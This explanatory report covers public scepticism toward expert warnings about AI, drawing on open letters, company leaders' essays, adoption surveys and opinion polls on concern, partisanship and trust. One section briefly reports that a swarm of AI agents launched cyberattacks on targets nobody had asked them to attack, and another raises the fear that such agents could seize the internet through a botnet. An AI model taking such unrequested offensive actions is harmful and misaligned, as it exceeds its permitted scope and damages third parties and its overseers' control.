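# Public scepticism toward expert warnings about AI, and the apparent contradiction with its adoption by industry

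## The warnings, the companies and the spread of AI

Since 2023, many AI researchers and several heads of AI companies have warned publicly that the technology could do severe harm, up to human extinction. Over the same period, frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable AI models, have raced to build better ones, and a growing number of firms and households have started to use them. Many people find these facts hard to reconcile. They reason that the makers of AI would stop if they believed their own warnings, and that ordinary businesses would keep away if the danger were real.

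A September 2026 instalment of *Behind the Curtain*, a column from the American news outlet Axios, illustrated the difficulty with two people. One is a mid-career manager who has little time to experiment, uses AI mostly as a search engine and for tidying emails, and doesn't understand the hype. The other is a data scientist at Anthropic who spends all day watching the models improve and the evenings discussing with colleagues whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Their views differ partly because company staff work with new models weeks before release and see early training results months ahead, so they are often warning about progress that nobody outside can observe.

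The companies then have trouble saying anything that people will believe. They say today's AI will transform daily life, but the manager's own experience suggests otherwise. When they warn that tomorrow's AI could be vastly more powerful and dangerous, the manager naturally asks why they are racing to build it. Critics, in the column's words, "hear either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing".

The complaint dates back to at least February 2024, when Axios remarked on how much money was going into a technology whose creators thought it might wipe out humanity. Its technology editor, Scott Rosenberg, observed that believing in AI's gigantic power is self-serving for the people who build it, whether they expect it to save the world or end it. By September 2026 the argument had reached Congress, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning.

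### Four warnings and what they asked for

Recent warnings about AI began, for most purposes, with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted the labs and independent experts to use it to write shared safety rules. If the labs would not agree, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The institute listed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the signers. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk had also signed and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. The letter later passed 31,000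 signatures.

The letter called for a pause in developing new models and did not address the adoption of existing ones. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published a few days later, stated that the signers were not asking anyone to give up systems already on the market.

Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signers said in a single sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no measures and gave no date or probability. The Center wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show experts and the public how many other experts took those risks seriously.

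The signatures drew more attention than the wording. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei), along with executives from Microsoft and Google. Academics who did not run AI companies also signed, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton (who had left Google) and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Other signatories were professors at Chinese universities. The Center pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed.

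In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) shows the range of supporters, from Hinton to the Duke of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Writing for the Institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) highlights signatories who include retired military leaders, clergy and Nobel laureates, but no head of a frontier company. Russell, who signed, thought "ban" the wrong word and described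 the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures before anyone builds a technology that its own developers think could cause extinction.

The fourth warning came from the heads of AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei proposed first giving outside evaluators the same access as employees at each company, then having companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally seeking terms with authoritarian governments. Musk, who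 now heads the rival developer SpaceXAI, endorsed the essay within an hour. Altman and Hassabis followed the same day, Axios reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The call to "slow down" was more modest than the headlines implied. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, and that the 2023 pause had "made little sense" because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling a stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable. Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. An Associated Press report, published as ABC News' *AI rivals found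 rare agreement on safety* (2026), listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to even this milder plan.

The claim that "the experts want AI stopped" combines several different requests. One group asked for a six-month pause on training systems above a fixed level, and another asked for an open-ended ban on one kind of system. The company leaders asked for AI development to slow down while their own companies continued it.

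### Present harms, lost jobs and extinction

The warnings also concern different harms. Some, such as AI-made propaganda and cybercrime, are already happening. Job loss is partly a present complaint and partly a forecast. Warnings of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, concern a harm that is wholly in the future.

The 2023 letter contained four separate questions: whether to let machines flood public debate with untruth, whether to automate away all jobs, whether to build minds that might replace humans, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The Center for AI Safety's statement covers only extinction. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, separately described misinformation and malicious use as "immediate" risks that governments should also address.

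Experts use the word "catastrophic" for different kinds of harm, which obscures how their warnings differ. Axios reported in its 2024 column that Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI scholar at Stanford, had spoken of AI's "catastrophic risks to society" and meant misinformation, disruption of work, bias and loss of privacy. Others use the word for events that kill very many people. Amodei's most concrete fear in September 2026 falls between the two. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a new kind of disaster, though not extinction, and anyone can check by the autumn of 2027 whether agents have reached that level.

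Evidence against one of these warnings often has no bearing on another. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) cites a US Census Bureau survey that asked firms between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Of those that answered, 95.7% said it had made no difference, and the rest split about evenly between gains and losses. This is fair evidence against the claim that AI has already caused mass office job losses, but it doesn't address Hinton's warning.

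### How far AI has spread

Estimates of AI adoption by firms run from under a fifth to over two thirds, mostly because surveyors ask different people different questions. The longest official series for the United States comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Tabarrok notes that in September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025, about 10% did. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the measured rate rose to about 18%, more because of the new wording than because of new users.

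Growth under the broader wording has been steady. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's running table of the Bureau's results, gives 25.0% for the survey that ended on 1 November 2026. By then the Bureau had changed the question again, with little effect on the answers. Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that an executive order had required the Bureau to ask firms about their use of "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI.

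Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison's averages of six surveys put use at 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees and 23.3% among those with fewer than five. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

Other counts are higher. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. That figure appears to rest on data from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not resemble firms in general. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms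 actively use AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on jobs or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

Individuals have moved faster than most employers. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows that by November 2025 half of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) outside work, up from 36% in August 2024, and 41% of workers used it for their jobs. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares that 41% with the Census Bureau's figure of 18% of firms using AI. Large employers explain part of the gap, and some workers probably use tools their managers do not count.

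Regular use is less common. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that in November 2025, 21% of Americans used AI daily in their personal lives and 38% never used it there. Stanford HAI reports in *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) that 58% of employees worldwide use AI at work at least semi-regularly, and that the share is above 80% in India, China, Nigeria and a few other countries.

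Axios describes companies as "spending hundreds of billions" to accelerate AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been heading towards stock-market flotations that the Associated Press thought could set records, although OpenAI has said it will not go public in 2026 while it works on safety.

### Who builds, who buys and who studies

The term "the industry" often covers people who make quite different decisions. Frontier companies decide whether to train a more powerful model than any that exists, while firms that adopt AI decide whether a tool already on sale is worth its price. In Kent Applied's table, these adopters include about a quarter of American health care and social assistance businesses, a category that covers doctors' offices, nursing homes and child care. A clinic that buys AI software has made no public claim about extinction and does not contradict anyone by buying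 it. Researchers outside the companies, such as Bengio and Russell, make neither decision. The charge of inconsistency therefore applies most directly to the few people who have signed warnings and continued to build AI.

The groups that build AI, adopt it and warn about it partly overlap. Frontier companies are adopters too, and Amodei says their use of AI to build the next AI is the main reason progress sped up in 2026. Microsoft, whose chief technology officer and chief scientific officer both signed the 2023 statement, uses AI as well as selling it to other firms. Some researchers who warn about AI have also worked for the companies building it. Hinton was one of Google's AI leaders for ten years, and David Silver signed as both a scientist at Google DeepMind and a professor at University College London. Musk asked for a pause in 2023 and was promoting his own model within a year. There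 is far less overlap between adopters and those who warn. Hardly any of the prominent signers listed by the Center for AI Safety come from companies that mainly use AI or sell other things. One exception is the China president of the electronics maker HTC.

### Doubting the danger and doubting the speaker

"Scepticism" about expert warnings can mean doubting that AI could do the harm described. A manager who sees AI as a cleverer search engine is sceptical in this sense, and so is anyone who reasons, as Axios did in 2024, that new technologies usually turn out to be important, but less so than their sellers promised.

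People can also doubt whether the person giving a warning is sincere, well informed or free of an interest in the outcome. The September 2026 essay drew much of this kind of doubt. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for concentrating economic power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose "another bid for regulatory capture", an industry's attempt to bend regulation to its own advantage.

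People can distrust the executives who warn about AI and still believe the danger is real. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely, and calls the present race among barely regulated companies a recipe for the worst outcomes. But Karpf points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning that race and preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Karpf concludes that the warning deserves just enough belief to justify taking power away from Amodei. A poll measuring only trust in AI company leaders would group Karpf with people who think the whole subject is hype.

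Low issue priority is distinct from disbelief. People can accept that AI might end in catastrophe, believe the person who says so, and still rank the problem below rent, wages or health care when asked what the government should address first. Axios observed that much of the American backlash against AI until September 2026 had concerned lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, all problems that people could see. That pattern would fit people who do not believe in the larger danger, but it would equally fit people who do and have more pressing worries.

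## Whether the public disbelieves the warnings

Polls suggest that the public, at least in the United States, still believes the warnings about AI, although people who point to the contradiction between what AI companies say and do often assume otherwise. Most Americans say they worry that AI could threaten humanity, and a sizeable minority call extinction likely. Far fewer put AI among the issues that matter most to them, which is easy to mistake for disbelief.

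### Worry about AI in autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, eighteen days after Amodei's essay. The pollsters asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. They found that 73% were concerned (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"). Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% dismissed the danger outright, saying they were not concerned at all.

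Quinnipiac's interviewers call landlines and mobiles at random. They surveyed 1,397 adults for an earlier release with the same title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (30 March 2026). Its margin of error was 3.3 percentage points.

In the September survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Amodei's warning had been mainly about agents, so much of the public worry was about a different danger. These figures make both fears look more widespread than they are, because respondents weren't offered "neither" as an option. Only 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity, although a quarter of the sample had little or no concern about human survival, so some respondents must have been choosing between two dangers they didn't take very seriously.

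Support for precautions was higher still. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% favoured making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 81% thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14% put innovation first, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

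The 86% may not all believe in the danger, since people want safety rules for many things that they don't expect to kill them. Engagious (2026), an American consultancy, tested political messages about AI and found that respondents backed six policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" and stronger export controls on chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March, found that even among the few people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

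Other autumn polls also found that most Americans worry about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In a Politico poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The CBS poll also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Similarly, 47% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Slowing down is closer to what Amodei had asked for, while stopping is closer to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition.

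The Associated Press and NORC polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, the reason politicians most often give for not slowing down.

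These polls all followed a month of alarming headlines, but public concern had already grown before then. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In its June survey of 3,488 adults, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. In 2021, 37% were more concerned.

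Nearly all of that rise came between December 2022 and the start of August 2023, when concern went from 38% to 52%, according to detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026). It then moved by no more than two points. The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared in that period, but chatbots also first reached the general public then, so the trend doesn't show how much of the rise was due to the warnings. Later warnings seem to have changed little among older adults. Among people under 30, however, concern climbed from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026.

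Pew's question is about daily life, so the answers reflect unease about work, children and privacy as well as any fear of catastrophe. Someone could be in Pew's 52% and still think talk of extinction absurd. Jobs are a large part of the unease, with 71% of respondents expecting AI to leave the United States with fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024.

Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to calm people. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. In 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. This is evidence against the idea that people fear AI only until they try it, though it doesn't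 show that using AI causes worry, because early users of a technology differ from other people in many ways.

### Worry without priority

In early summer, the online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters about the risk of extinction from AI and the issues that mattered most to them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely without ranking AI as important.

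If the quarter who didn't rank AI came from the 27% who thought extinction likely, then about two in 27 of those who thought it likely, or 7%, put AI in their top two issues. The rate among all voters was 6%. Because of rounding, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%, but even at the upper end, expecting AI to end the human race made surprisingly little difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue.

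There is probably some truth in the view that these voters don't really believe what they told the pollster. Answering "likely" commits them to nothing, and someone who truly expected extinction would surely rank it above petrol prices. But people treat other enormous dangers in much the same way. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, yet hardly anyone would say that disarmament decides American elections.

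Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical to voters until they can see it in their own lives. As evidence, the magazine's staff noted that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain compared the situation to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, when polls gave little indication of how much the ruling would hurt Republicans in 2022. If the comparison holds, opinion could move quickly after a disaster, though Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would not move without one.

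Quinnipiac's March poll found a similar gap between people's general expectations and their personal worries. Seventy percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of those with a job were concerned that AI might make their own obsolete. This gap makes it less surprising that people can expect AI to harm humanity and still vote on other issues.

Some may also feel that nothing can be done. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, named job loss as his first worry about AI, brought up the film *Terminator*, and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". One interview can't establish how common that feeling is, but it shows that a person can take a danger seriously and still see no point in making it a political demand.

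AI also competes with other issues for people's attention. Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and its *Most Important Problem* shows 31% naming an economic one at the start of September 2026, down from 38% a month earlier. The AP-NORC respondents did not have to choose between issues. They could call human control of AI very important and say the same about jobs, the environment and economic growth, and most of them did. Eight in ten people can therefore call an issue important while only 6% put it in their top two.

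The Argument held its poll before the September warnings, so AI may since have risen above 6%.

### Why some people disagreed in 2023

Polls about worry over AI provide little information about the people who reject the warnings. The most useful evidence on that group is a three-year-old survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which asked Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement on extinction, published in 2023. 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

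The researchers then put the statement to 1,101 new people and asked them to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into eight themes, counting some explanations under more than one.

The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Many of these people objected to the statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war and pandemics, or thought climate change more urgent. Younger respondents gave this reason more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%). Because the objection is about AI's ranking among other problems, it shows that the gap between belief and priority in The Argument's poll already existed in 2023, though at that time it led people to disagree with a warning outright.

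The next most common answer, given by 23.4%, was that AI would not cause extinction, though some of these respondents feared other harms, such as governments turning AI on their own citizens. A further 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet. One recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that humanity was still here. Another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. Like the manager in the Axios column, they judged the technology's future by its current version. The researchers were struck that so many treated AI's present limits as decisive without saying why it would not improve soon or why there would be time to respond if it did. Because these answers depended on what AI could do in 2023, the same people might well answer differently today.

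The remaining themes were less common. Some respondents said humans would keep AI under control (8.8%), and the same share pointed to AI's benefits. Others thought AI could not cause such harm because it lacked intelligence, feelings or autonomy (5.0%), or dismissed the idea as science fiction (2.9%). Two people (0.6%) argued that AI has no physical body.

None of the eight themes concerns the conduct or motives of AI companies. Two of the comments that Rethink Priorities quotes mention companies in passing. One respondent thought companies could clearly control their models, because they had filtered out illegal and sexual content. The other complained that the "tech giants" had never taken responsibility for what social media became, and gave this as a reason to sympathise with people who worry about AI. Neither argued that companies would not build something so dangerous, or that the warnings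 were a sales technique.

That is only moderate evidence against the idea that the apparent contradiction explains people's disbelief. The sample was small, and Rethink Priorities did not weight it to match the American population. The sentence people were reacting to didn't mention companies, so they had little reason to bring them up. People also don't always know why they hold an opinion, as the researchers acknowledged. And in 2023 the public had had much less time to watch the companies race.

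Later evidence shows that people do bring up companies when they can answer at greater length. In 2026 YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask Americans open questions about AI, and 32% discussed corporate responsibility, a theme that included profit motives and a lack of transparency. The conversations were about AI in general, so they can't show how many people doubt the danger because of the companies.

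### How the question changes the answer

The share of Americans who seem to accept the danger ranges from about a quarter to about three quarters, depending on the poll. Much of that range comes from how the questions are worded. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned. In a March 2026 YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, and 45% were not. The 73% and 41% figures make a good comparison because both combine people who were "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

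YouGov's figure was lower even though "a technology" covers nuclear weapons and anything else humans might invent, as well as AI. The most likely reason is that YouGov asked about a stronger claim. Quinnipiac asked about systems that *could potentially threaten* survival, and YouGov about a technology that *will cause* the end of humanity. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% can truthfully say they are concerned about the first but not the second.

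Events between March and September might also have raised the later figure. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that when YouGov asked about AI by name in September, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned that it would end humanity. Even the liberal figure was well below Quinnipiac's average for all adults. The way people answered may also have mattered. Only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents, who spoke to a live interviewer by telephone, gave no opinion, whereas about 14% of YouGov's respondents in March did not commit themselves either way.

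Asking whether an outcome is "likely" is a stricter test than asking whether people are "concerned" about it, but some respondents use "likely" loosely. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans how likely each of nine possible causes was to wipe out humanity. For AI, 44% answered "at least somewhat likely", fewer than for nuclear weapons, world war (67%) or an act of God (62%). A quarter gave the same answer for an alien invasion. They can hardly have meant a considered probability of more than one half, and some of The Argument's 27% probably used the word just as loosely. The difference between 44% and 27% doesn't show that fear has declined, because the two polls used different questions and The Argument included only registered voters.

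Limiting how many threats people can choose lowers the percentage who name each one. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three causes they thought most likely to bring about human extinction (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change at 34% and a pandemic at 26%. Someone who thinks six of the causes are somewhat likely has to leave out three, so a threat can score low on such a list even if nobody has become less afraid of it.

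Time limits also matter. When YouGov asked in 2023 whether AI might wipe out humanity, it set no date, so a respondent thinking of the year 2400 could answer yes. Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 adults that April, partly to repeat YouGov's work, and asked separately about extinction within ten years and within fifty. People who told the same organisation that AI was "not yet" a threat might answer no to the ten-year question but yes to one with no date, so the choice of question could determine whether a pollster counted them as sceptics or believers.

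Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster presents, probably inflated the 59% agreement with the CAIS statement. A fairer question would also have offered the opposite view, for instance that governments have more urgent things to do. But the wording also worked against agreement. The statement combines a claim that the risk exists, a claim that it deserves priority and a comparison with nuclear war, and the follow-up showed that many people had trouble with the comparison. Some of the 26% who disagreed would presumably have accepted a plainer warning.

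Finally, poll questions about AI bring it to mind. Gallup's question about the country's most important problem does not mention AI, so it better measures what people think about unprompted, but it is a poor guide to what they believe about AI.

Outright dismissal of the warnings is consistently uncommon. Quinnipiac found 11% "not concerned at all" with a mildly worded question, and YouGov found 19% with a much stronger one. The 2026 polls also show little sign of a majority who think extinction is likely. Most Americans fall between these positions, worried by a possibility they haven't thought through in detail.

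### Trump's "hoax" posts and the party gap

Opinions of that sort can be easy to shift, particularly when a politician tells supporters what to think, as President Trump did on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay. According to the Associated Press account in the Daily News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026), he posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and attributed efforts to limit the technology to a "SICK conspiracy". In another post, quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he called himself the "Hoax Buster". He also compared fears about AI to warnings about climate change, a subject on which Republican and Democratic voters had long been divided.

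Republicans and Democrats did not differ sharply over AI. In June 2025 they were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about it, according to Pew figures in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), though Republicans had been more concerned in earlier years. That October the research group Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern. The Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump, and AI regulation split the parties least.

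The parties looked further apart after the posts. The polls below include one taken that same week, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and an earlier YouGov poll (2026) about the speed of AI's progress.

| Date of poll | Source | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Pew | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
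| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| March 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| 18–21 September 2026 | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| 24–28 September 2026 | Ortutay and Sanders | AI is developing too fast | about three-quarters | about half |

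The two questions about speed come closest to a before-and-after comparison. The gap between the parties was 5 points around the start of June and roughly 25 in late September, with most of the change among Republicans. That is what one would expect if Republicans had taken their cue from Trump. But different organisations conducted the two polls, with different samples and slightly different wording, and these differences could explain much of the change.

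The parties had also begun to separate before September. In March, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but Democrats were 21 points more likely to be "very concerned". The ideological gap also has an older source. YouGov found that between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Nearly all of that divergence comes from the rise among liberals, which Trump's posts are unlikely to have caused.

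Conservatives had also been unconvinced by the company leaders' warnings before Trump accused the leaders of a conspiracy. In its first round of message tests, reported in August, Engagious told people that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

The posts may have a limited effect. About half of Republicans still told AP-NORC pollsters that AI was developing too fast, at least ten days after Trump had called the danger a hoax. Only about half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten said neither party was. Among all adults, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue. People usually take cues from politicians they trust on a subject, and few Americans seem to trust any politician on AI. They trust the heads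 of AI companies even less, with 74% telling Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in them.

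## Whom the public trusts on AI

Trusting a speaker means believing that they are competent, that they are honest and that they share your interests. The 74% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in AI company leaders may have doubted any of these three things. A patient, for example, can think a surgeon is highly skilled and still suspect that the surgeon recommends operations for the fee.

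People who think an AI executive is incompetent have reason to ignore the executive's warnings and other forecasts, but those who doubt only that the executive shares their interests have reason to fear what the company will do next.

Most polls ask for a single verdict on trust. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026), for instance, measures trust in AI brands by asking people whether they trust each one to "do the right thing". Pollsters may also use "trust in AI" to mean trust in a chatbot's answers, the companies that build it, the people who run those companies, the firms that use it, AI scientists, or the governments that regulate them all. The public rates each of these differently.

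### Skilled but not trusted

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) is the study that best separates the parts of trust, in this case trust in scientists. It draws on a national panel of American adults run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Between 1,538 and 1,716 panel members answered each survey, which covered climate scientists in November 2023, and AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025.

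Respondents scored each group from 1 to 5 on thirteen items, which the researchers combined into five factors: credibility (whether people can believe the scientists), prudence (whether scientists are careful about the consequences of their work), unbiasedness (whether they keep their own leanings out of it), self-correction (whether the field catches its mistakes and fraud) and benefit (whether the field helps the country and the respondent). Higher scores are always more favourable, so a low score for unintended consequences means people expect more of them.

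In both years, AI scientists scored significantly lower overall than either climate scientists or scientists in general. The latter two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

| Item | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 | AI scientists, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.91 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 3.56 | 2.97 |
| Share the respondent's values | 3.31 | 3.19 | 2.67 |
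| Unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.85 | 2.33 |
| Benefit the respondent | 3.29 | 3.88 | 3.34 |
| Mistakes caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Fraud prevented | 3.19 | 3.17 | 3.11 |

Americans consider AI scientists competent, and their doubts are mostly about whose interests those scientists serve and where the work is leading. AI scientists' competence score is well above the midpoint of 3 and only 0.26 below that of scientists in general. The gap is at least twice as large for trustworthiness and shared values. People also think the field catches mistakes and prevents fraud about as well as the rest of science.

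Walter and colleagues attribute the poor overall rating mainly to the perception of unintended consequences. AI scientists received their lowest score in either year on this measure, which also showed the largest gap between them and climate scientists. People can hold this view and still think highly of the scientists' skill, because even capable people can release a technology that has effects they didn't plan. Press coverage had also turned towards AI's harmful by-products, though the researchers did not test whether the coverage caused the perception. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found the same worry in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, reported in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*. In that survey, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% expected valuable ones.

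However, unintended consequences may matter somewhat less than this suggests. In 2025, AI scientists trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59) than on unintended consequences (0.52). They trailed climate scientists by almost the same amount, about 0.65, on each of trustworthiness, shared values and unintended consequences.

The unintended-consequences item also mixes trust in scientists with belief in the danger. Anyone who accepts Hinton's warning that AI could escape human control ought to give AI scientists a very low score on it. Part of the scientists' poor rating could therefore come from people who believe the warnings some of them have given, so not all of it should be read as scepticism about the scientists.

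The overall score for AI scientists did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as people got used to AI. The researchers took this as evidence that the public was not in a passing panic over something new. One year is a short time to test that, but if familiarity reassured people, the ratings should have begun to improve by then.

Opinion of AI scientists depended very little on politics, which gave them one advantage over climate scientists. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. The gap for AI scientists was 0.48 in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Political ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists, but only 2% for AI scientists in 2025.

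When opinion of a group of scientists follows party lines, many people will dismiss the group's warnings before hearing the evidence, and better evidence from the same scientists won't help much. In early 2025, Americans in both parties were cool towards AI scientists, but few had a partisan reason to reject what they said. In *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summary of the study, Walter said that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

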